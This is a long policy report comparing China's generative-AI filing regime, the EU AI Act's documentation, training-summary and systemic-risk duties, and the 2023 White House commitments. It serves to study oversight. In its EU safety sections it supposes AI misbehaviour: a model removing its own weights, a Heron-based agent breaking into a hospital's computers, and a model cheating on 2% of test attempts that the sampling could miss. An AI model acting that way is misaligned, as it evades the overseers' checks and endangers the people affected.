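Much of what the CAC checks also protects ordinary users. Under the 2025 standard, companies need consent or another legal basis before they train on personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. They must let users turn off training on their conversations, and a control in a menu should take no more than four clicks to reach. Services suitable for children must let guardians set limits, such as maximum usage time. The assessor is expected to look for records and try the controls rather than rely on promises in the privacy policy.

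The procedure's main weakness as safety oversight is its choice of tests. The CAC has the authority to stop a launch, but the standard focuses on prohibited content and common consumer harms. Officials could use the same two-stage review to ask for evidence about weapons or cyberattacks, if they had the expertise to judge it. Some Chinese developers voluntarily publish safety reports, which the filing standard does not require.

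Approval may also go out of date as a model changes. The standard requires a new in-house assessment after an important update, but no outside test. The CAC's announcement for September and October 2026 recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing. Developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates probably reach the public without appearing in the announcements. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models in rapid succession.

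### What escapes the procedure

Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train its most capable model and use it internally to write code or build the next model without filing anything under the Measures. According to 朱 and 吕, a company also doesn't normally need to file a closed question-and-answer tool for its own staff. Data protection and cybersecurity laws still apply, but they do not require the company to tell the CAC what its model can do.

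It is less clear whether the rules cover services sold only to other businesses. A supplier may argue that a few corporate customers are not "the public", and many such services have no obvious power to shape opinion. But under the Measures, companies that offer a model through a programming interface are providers, and 朱 and 吕 warn that the rules may also apply to a company whose business software includes a text or image generator.

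The Measures regulate services and do not mention publishing a model's weights for download. If a Chinese company hosts an unfiled open model and offers it to the public, that company generally has to file, though the original developer may not have had to when it released the weights.

A model that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad needs no filing either. Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies block services from abroad that break Chinese rules. Foreign companies can also file. Apple completed a filing in November 2026 to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

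On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and companies must register exports of these technologies with the ministry in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and does not cover foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

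## The EU's documentation duties for general-purpose AI models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products, to prepare four kinds of information. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. No EU official has to approve a model before launch, whereas the CAC must approve a Chinese chatbot.

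| Duty | Recipient | When the recipient gets it | Do open-source models escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities | On request | Yes |
| Information for integration (Annex XII) | Downstream providers | When they build on the model or plan to | Yes |
| Copyright policy | None named in the Act | No deadline for publication | No |
| Summary of training content | Public | By the time the model goes on the EU market | No |

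As a rough guide, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate content such as text or images, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers of the most capable models also have safety duties under Article 55.

### The technical file and the downstream version

The two annexes list the minimum contents of the first two documents. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, combines the lists in a Model Documentation Form. A company fills in one form and gives each recipient the entries meant for it.

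| Entry | Authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, usage policy, licence, release date | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Formats of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with maximum sizes |
| Outside hardware and software the model works with | No | Yes |
| Training data: type, origin, cleaning and filtering | Yes | Yes |
| Training data: amount, selection, checks for bias and unsuitable sources | Yes | No |
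| Training methods and reasons for the main design choices | Yes | No |
| Computation and time used for training | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No |

The computation figure matters most for safety oversight, because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in the class with extra safety duties. Energy consumption matters more to environmental policymakers. For models below that class, neither annex requires developers to disclose safety test results.

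Companies that sign the Code complete the form before they put a model on the EU market, keep it up to date and store it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office sees the form only if it requests it, and national authorities send their requests through the AI Office. An accurate and complete form could therefore go unread until something went wrong.

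Downstream providers also have to request information. Signatories publish contact details for these requests and have 14 days to reply unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. Signatories may withhold trade secrets.

Article 78 requires the authorities to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. They may request only what they strictly need to assess a risk or use their powers, and they must secure the information and delete it once they no longer need it. They may still exchange information with each other and issue warnings, for example about a dangerous flaw, but researchers and journalists cannot expect to read the documentation itself.

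The open-source exemption removes the first two duties if the developer lets anyone use, change and share the model and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The reasoning is that downstream providers can examine such a model directly. But the weights reveal little about the training data, so the developer must still provide the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with extra safety duties.

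### The copyright policy

The Act requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but not to publish it. EU law lets companies copy material for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, so the policy must explain how the provider finds and respects opt-outs.

The Code also requires signatories' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to obey robots.txt, a file that states what crawlers may copy from a website. The crawlers must not get around paywalls and must avoid sites on an official list of persistent infringers. Signatories must name a contact for rights holders and answer their complaints. The Code encourages them to publish a summary of the policy.

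### The template for the training summary

The public summary is the only one of the four documents that outsiders can routinely read. The Act calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) defines what that means. The summary covers every stage of training and every kind of data, whether or not copyright protects it.

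| Subject | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Total amount | One of three size ranges each for text, images, audio and video |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether such licences exist, and for what type of content |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
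| Pages collected by its own crawlers | Crawler's name and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it was used, and from which services |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it if they are on the market, general information about any others |
| Illegal content | General description of the measures to remove it |

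The size ranges are very wide. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training.

The list of domain names is the most specific requirement. Providers must name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, though small companies may name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper could check whether its site appears, but a novelist could not look up a book, because the Commission decided that a list of individual works would go beyond a summary. The Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer rights holders' questions about domains outside the top 10%.

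The Commission asks only for broad answers, to protect trade secrets such as the exact mix of data. It requires little information about licensed material because the rights holders already know about it from the contracts they signed.

Little in the template concerns severe risks. The entry on illegal content covers child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, but no entry requires a provider to say whether it removed papers on dangerous viruses.

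### The summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. OpenAI ticked the largest size range in all four categories: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, a million hours of audio and a million hours of video.

The only large public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which it lists as a source of text. It also ticks the boxes for public datasets of images, audio and video, but names none. If a company used 33 or fewer public datasets of one type, at least one of them must exceed 3% of the total, since 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. OpenAI must therefore have used at least 34 public datasets of each of these three types, or left out names that the template requires.

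The template requires domain names, but OpenAI gives categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", so a publisher can't tell whether OpenAI crawled its site. The template has yes and no boxes for licensing agreements with rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

Some entries are more helpful. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners know which one to block. It tells users that their conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex may be used for training, depending on their settings. It also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. It says its crawled data dates from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, but does not explain where the earliest pages came from.

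Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is similar. It lists types of site instead of domains, and adds that they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. But it also publicly confirms that some of the synthetic training data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. It does not name those models or say how much data they supplied.

### Checks on compliance

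Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report the first systematic check of training-content summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They searched the web and model providers' sites in January 2026, five months after the duty began, and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not claim to follow it.

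They scored these five documents on 242 points, giving more weight to important points. "Transparency" measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measured whether readers could find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
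| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

A low score does not by itself prove a breach, because the researchers counted optional fields as required in order to reward providers that went beyond the minimum. Readers may also learn little from a form that scores well. Bria AI, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Still, the results show that small organisations can complete the form well, so large ones cannot credibly blame a lack of staff.

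Many more summaries appeared once the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. It can now demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). None listed the websites crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version, although each version contains different pages. Many summaries were also hard to find. For example, OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

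By early December the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, and the lab had graded 64 of them. Small European projects such as Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France got the best grades. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ for transparency, and GPT-6 Astra's received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August the researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, but the December list also included ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

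The same list names 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and some of the gaps may be lawful. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if the contents would be identical, and a variant's summary needs to cover only its additional training data. If OpenAI built Sol on a model that already has a summary, it might not need a separate one for Sol.

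Providers can also exploit the longer deadline for older models. Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, warned in its 2025 paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that a company might present a new model as an update to one from before August 2025 and so delay publishing its summary until 2027. In late August 2026, the Commission contacted developers that had not published a summary as part of its first information requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

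### Who signed the Code

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September. The September list still included all the large developers that had signed, including Anthropic. The original list had no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed.

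xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta also said that the Code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

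This objection is partly fair, because the copyright chapter contains duties that are not in Article 53, such as the complaints procedure. But the documentation form mostly repeats what the annexes already require, so Meta still has to do most of that work even though it refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed the Code has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures satisfy the law, and Latham & Watkins expects the office to look for measures comparable to those in the Code.

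Signing the Code has made little visible difference to the training summaries. The template is compulsory whether or not a provider signs, and Meta has published summaries for three of its Muse models. They received a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades as most of Anthropic's, although Anthropic signed the whole Code. Before the large companies published their summaries, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that signatories were ignoring even a diluted template.

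### The dispute over paperwork

Critics see these duties as paperwork for copyright owners and business customers, and some copyright owners are dissatisfied too. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* criticises the template for lacking the detail the federation had repeatedly called for. An author may learn from a summary that a company used "press publications", but the AI Office will not check whether it used a particular article. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that the author must prove this in a national court.

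In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that more detail would solve the problem. He calls current summaries "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. In his view, a list of contents does not explain why a company chose certain data, and those choices determine whose interests it protects. For example, a crawler's rules for selecting pages can favour older, well-linked sites in English. An outsider who knew only that the crawler collected "news" could not challenge those rules.

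The main argument for the duties is that downstream providers can't manage risks they don't know about. Suppose a company uses another firm's model to build a medication adviser for pharmacies in Slovenia. If the training data contained little Slovenian, the adviser may misread questions about doses. A company that knows this can test the product in Slovenian, restrict what it answers or choose another model. A company that doesn't may discover the problem only after a customer is injured. The Commission similarly says that information on training data can help downstream providers judge the data's diversity and take precautions against bias.

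This is a good argument for giving information to downstream providers, but the current lists only partly support it. Under Article 53, the information should give these providers a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. Yet the minimum list in Annex XII doesn't include test results, known failures or safeguards that the customer should keep switched on. The pharmacy company would learn the maximum length of a prompt, but the list would not entitle it to the model's error rate on medical questions. It could request more, and according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. A small customer may still hesitate to report the supplier its product depends on.

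### High-risk systems

The pharmacy company may have its own disclosure duties if its product is a "high-risk" system, the Act's term for AI with sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, whichever model it runs on. Providers of such systems must compile a technical file under Annex IV, covering the system's purpose, design, data, test results, human oversight and risk management. They must also enter many of these systems in a public EU database. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes. For AI in regulated products such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay makes the Annex XII information less useful for now, because it is partly meant to help downstream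 providers meet these duties.

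## The EU's confidential safety reports on the most capable models

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, or "systemic risk". Most of these developers have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signatories of its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a confidential Model Report when they release such a model. The report includes their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

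### When a model has systemic risk

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of the non-profit's annotated copy of the Act, gives the legal definition of systemic risk. The definition covers risks that are specific to "high-impact capabilities", can spread widely, and would significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights.

Under Article 51 in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

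*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the threshold.

The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure but only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less computation, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. Recital 111 of the Act therefore calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding tests of capability.

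The threshold may also cover too many models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes the relevant part of the Code and a July 2025 statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. Reading reports on hundreds of fairly ordinary models would leave the AI Office less time for the few at the frontier.

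The Commission can correct both kinds of error case by case. Under Article 52, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but must prove it. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria from Annex XIII such as the model's size and the quality of its data. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

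### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to:

- evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from developing, selling or using them
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the models and the computers they run on against attack

The article requires developers to report incidents, and to report other information only if the Commission asks for it. The Model Report and most of the deadlines come from the Code. Developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, may comply by other adequate means.

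### An invented model, from training plan to release

Suppose a European company that has signed the Code approves a plan on 1 February 2027 to train a model called Heron. The model will have 300 billion parameters and learn from 20 trillion tokens, so training will take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The company aims to release it on 1 September.

| Latest date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
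| 15 February 2027 | Notify the Commission that Heron will exceed the threshold |
| 15 March 2027 | Approve its safety framework |
| 22 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the full framework |
| 1 September 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report and release Heron |
| 1 March 2028 | Update the Model Report |
| 1 September 2028 | Reassess the framework |

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Heron will cross the threshold. According to Recital 112, training takes a great deal of planning, including allocating computing power in advance, so a company can know this early. Heron will cross the threshold just over a quarter of the way through training, but the notification is due before then. The notification has to contain only the evidence that the model meets the threshold.

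The framework is due within four weeks of the notification and no later than two weeks before release. It sets out the company's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each major risk, the company defines measurable levels of danger, including at least one that Heron has not reached. It then describes the safeguards each level would require and estimates when its models will reach that level. For biological weapons, one level might be the ability to guide a novice through producing a known virus.

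The company chooses these levels itself. It must justify them and leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

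During training, the company runs quick tests at points it set in advance, for example after a certain amount of computation. It does a full assessment before release. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

The Model Report is due by the day of release, but the company can release the model before anyone at the AI Office has read it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, which in Heron's case means by 22 September. It must meanwhile supply an interim report with its reasons for going ahead, but it can leave the test results for the full report. The AI Office could therefore have the company's conclusion for three weeks with little of the evidence for it, which is too long if the company has published the weights.

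After release, the company must update the report whenever something seriously undermines its case for accepting the risk, such as an incident or a new tool that makes Heron more capable. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before offering the new version to customers. The company must also update reports on its most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

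If a company uses its best model only internally, the model has no release date and so no deadline for a Model Report. The AI Office may still learn something about such models from the reports on released ones. Each report must describe how the company uses the released model to develop or check other models, and how the company's more advanced models may differ from it.

### What a Model Report contains

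| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| The model | Architecture, capabilities, tendencies and training; the versions in use; the principles it should follow and the instructions it receives before every conversation |
| Reasons for going ahead | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, when that would cease to be true, and how the company made the decision |
| Risk assessment | Estimated risks with and without safeguards; all relevant test results and methods; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
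| Safeguards | Safety measures and their limitations; security measures and the attackers they should stop |
| Plans | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months |
| Outside reports | Findings of external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason why no evaluator took part |
| Wider changes | Discoveries that affect risk more generally, such as much cheaper training or models whose reasoning people can no longer follow |

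The company's reasons for releasing a model are the most useful part of the report because they give an argument that someone can check, not just a set of scores. For example, Heron without its safeguards might help some novices plan the production of a virus, but the company might release it anyway because its filters block nearly all such requests. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which this argument would fail, such as someone finding a reliable way around the filters. If that happened, the AI Office could cite the report and demand a new assessment.

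The company must also disclose how it tried to bring out Heron's full abilities in testing, and what access and resources the testers had. The Code requires the testers to be as skilled as the attackers they are worried about.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to the company. An American company that tested its model with classified nuclear information might therefore have to leave out the results.

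### Outside evaluations and when a company may skip them

Signatories must also have independent experts test the model. These evaluators must not depend financially on the company, and the company must give them enough access, time and computing power. The Code suggests that 20 business days is long enough to evaluate most risks.

A company needs no outside evaluator in two cases. One is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from insignificant differences, and the company must have no other reason to expect greater risk. This exception spares the AI Office and the evaluators much repeated work. But the company makes the comparison itself, and the earlier model may be one released before the Code appeared, which nobody has assessed under the Code's rules.

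The other exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Heron's developer would have to open such a call by 7 July to leave 20 business days for the search and another 20 for testing before 1 September. A company that starts too late should not qualify, although it has a commercial reason to claim that it started early enough.

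After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. These evaluators may find dangers that the company's own report missed. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

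### Deadlines for serious incidents

The time a signatory has to report an incident depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or their removal by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
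| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must also report an incident if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The initial report covers what happened, whom it harmed, which model was involved and what the company has done about it. Until the company resolves the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

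The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Suppose an AI agent based on Heron breaks into a hospital's computers, and investigators take six weeks to trace the attack to the model. The company could then report nearly seven weeks after the attack and still be on time. A company that monitors its model closely will find out sooner and have to report sooner. This slightly rewards companies that monitor less closely, so the Code requires signatories to watch for incidents, including by checking media and police reports.

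If the hospital's defences had stopped the agent, the attack would have been a near miss, and near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. The developer might have to update its Model Report, but only "within a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office could therefore learn late about an event that could help it prevent similar attacks.

### What the public gets

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report describes the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms. Signatories may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. They do not have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

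There are good reasons to keep the full reports confidential. They contain samples of dangerous answers, the weak points of each safeguard and details of how the company protects its weights, which would help an attacker. They also contain the company's plans for the next six months, which would help its rivals. And a company that expected journalists and opposing lawyers to read its report would be more likely to leave out its doubts, which the AI Office needs to know about.

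Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. A university biologist who never sees a test of virology knowledge cannot point out that it was too easy, and other developers cannot learn from a safeguard that failed. If the AI Office did nothing about an alarming report, voters would have no way of knowing. The company makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary.

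These arguments apply to different parts of the report. Publishing the samples or the security measures could do damage, but no attacker would benefit from learning how much risk a company accepts, who tested its model, or why nobody outside the company did. The Code could require signatories to publish these facts and keep the rest confidential.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the following powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. They apply wherever a company is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

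| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information it received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Require safety measures (Article 93) | When an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" |
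| Impose a fine (Article 101) | When a company has broken the rules, intentionally or through negligence |

The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. The company has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

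*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, to demand source code, weights and the same access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. Otherwise, the company could learn which questions they asked and prepare its next model for them. The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work after considering their business ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

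Article 93 requires one of these evaluations before the Commission can order new safeguards, so a Model Report alone is not enough, however worrying it is. The Commission can restrict a model without an evaluation. In urgent cases, the 2026 regulation also lets it temporarily block a release if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. Talks can be quicker than a legal dispute, and companies may speak more freely in them. But outsiders cannot see what the AI Office asked for or what it accepted. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman publicly reminded developers that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

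### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

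Euractiv interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, and describes two separate strands:

| | Safety | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies |
| Subjects | Protection against theft of the model by people or AI, access for outside evaluators, use of outsiders' safety advice, monitoring after release | How the company complies with EU copyright rules |
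| How the Commission chose them | It left out some developers with which it was already in close contact | They had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions |

Mätzler's account supports this division, since he writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine for ignoring that one too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents.

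The copyright questions were easier to target because anyone can see when a training summary is missing. Outsiders can't see poor security or a badly designed test, so the AI Office had to ask the companies to describe their own practices. It will need other evidence to know whether the answers are true.

### Can the AI Office check what companies declare?

In November 2026, three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter centred on this problem. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computation and test results.

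Heron's release process supports the complaint. Its developer calculates the amount of computation, defines the acceptable level of risk, runs most of the tests and chooses the outside evaluator. It also decides whether a later model is similar enough to skip outside testing, and it is the first to judge whether Heron contributed to an incident.

The AI Office can check some of these claims from company documents. It can use the rule of thumb above to compare the computation a company reports with the model size and amount of training data given in its technical file. A company that wanted to hide computation would have to falsify several figures consistently. To find a model that nobody has declared, the AI Office would need an independent source, such as a data centre's records or an employee.

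Test results are harder to check. The five random samples from each test let the AI Office see what the model actually did, but five is a small number. Suppose Heron cheats in 2% of its attempts at a task, and the company overlooks this. The chance that at least one of five samples shows the cheating is:

*1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%*

The AI Office would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. The Code allows the Office to ask for more samples, and requires the company to include any other transcript that is important for understanding a risk. But the company draws the samples and decides which transcripts are important.

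Relying on companies' declarations can be reasonable. Tax authorities rely on taxpayers' declarations because taxpayers know their own income best, and they use audits and penalties to discourage lies. The AI Act provides for both, but a penalty deters only if the authority is likely to discover the lie. If a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover has an expected cost of 0.3% of turnover, which may be less than the company would lose by delaying a successful product.

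The AI Office therefore has enough legal authority to verify what companies tell it, but it also needs enough skilled people to do so. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised its staff but wrote that they were "not many" and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit and 200 for enforcing the Act as a whole. They also urged the Commission to recruit more like Britain's AI Security Institute, which approaches specialists directly, hires quickly and pays technical staff much more than is usual in government.

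The AI Office has since gained outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying the safety of AI systems. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation or a designation. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company on the panel's behalf. But its members are advisers and cannot replace full-time inspectors.

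The Commission also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. The drafters had called for one a year earlier because existing legal protection for whistleblowers had gaps. An employee may know that the company ran a test badly, left out a result or trained a model it did not declare. The AI Office could use such a report to decide which of many plausible files to examine first.

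Checking every model would take far more work. If a team needs 20 business days for each of the four main risks, it needs 16 weeks to evaluate one model. Evaluating ten models a year would take more than three teams working year-round, not counting time spent reading Model Reports or investigating incidents.

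## The 2023 White House commitments and what companies published

On 21 July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, the Biden White House announced that seven companies had agreed, at its request, to eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and trust. The companies faced no legal penalty for breaking them.

### Eight promises, sixteen companies

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House (2023) announced on 12 September 2023 that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had also signed. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

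The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains these commitments:

| Commitment | Who would learn something from it |
|---|---|
| 1. Have internal and external red teams test models | The public, from a description of the procedures |
| 2. Work toward sharing information on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | Other companies and governments |
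| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft and insiders | Nobody |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses | The company itself |
| 5. Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | Users |
| 6. Report capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses | The public |
| 7. Do research on risks to society | Nobody in particular |
| 8. Use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change | Nobody in particular |

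The second, fourth and sixth commitments matter most for safety oversight, and the sixth is the most specific. In the sixth, companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public release, covering safety evaluations, serious limitations, effects such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. But the text sets no deadline, so a company could publish its report a month after the release and still claim to have kept the commitment.

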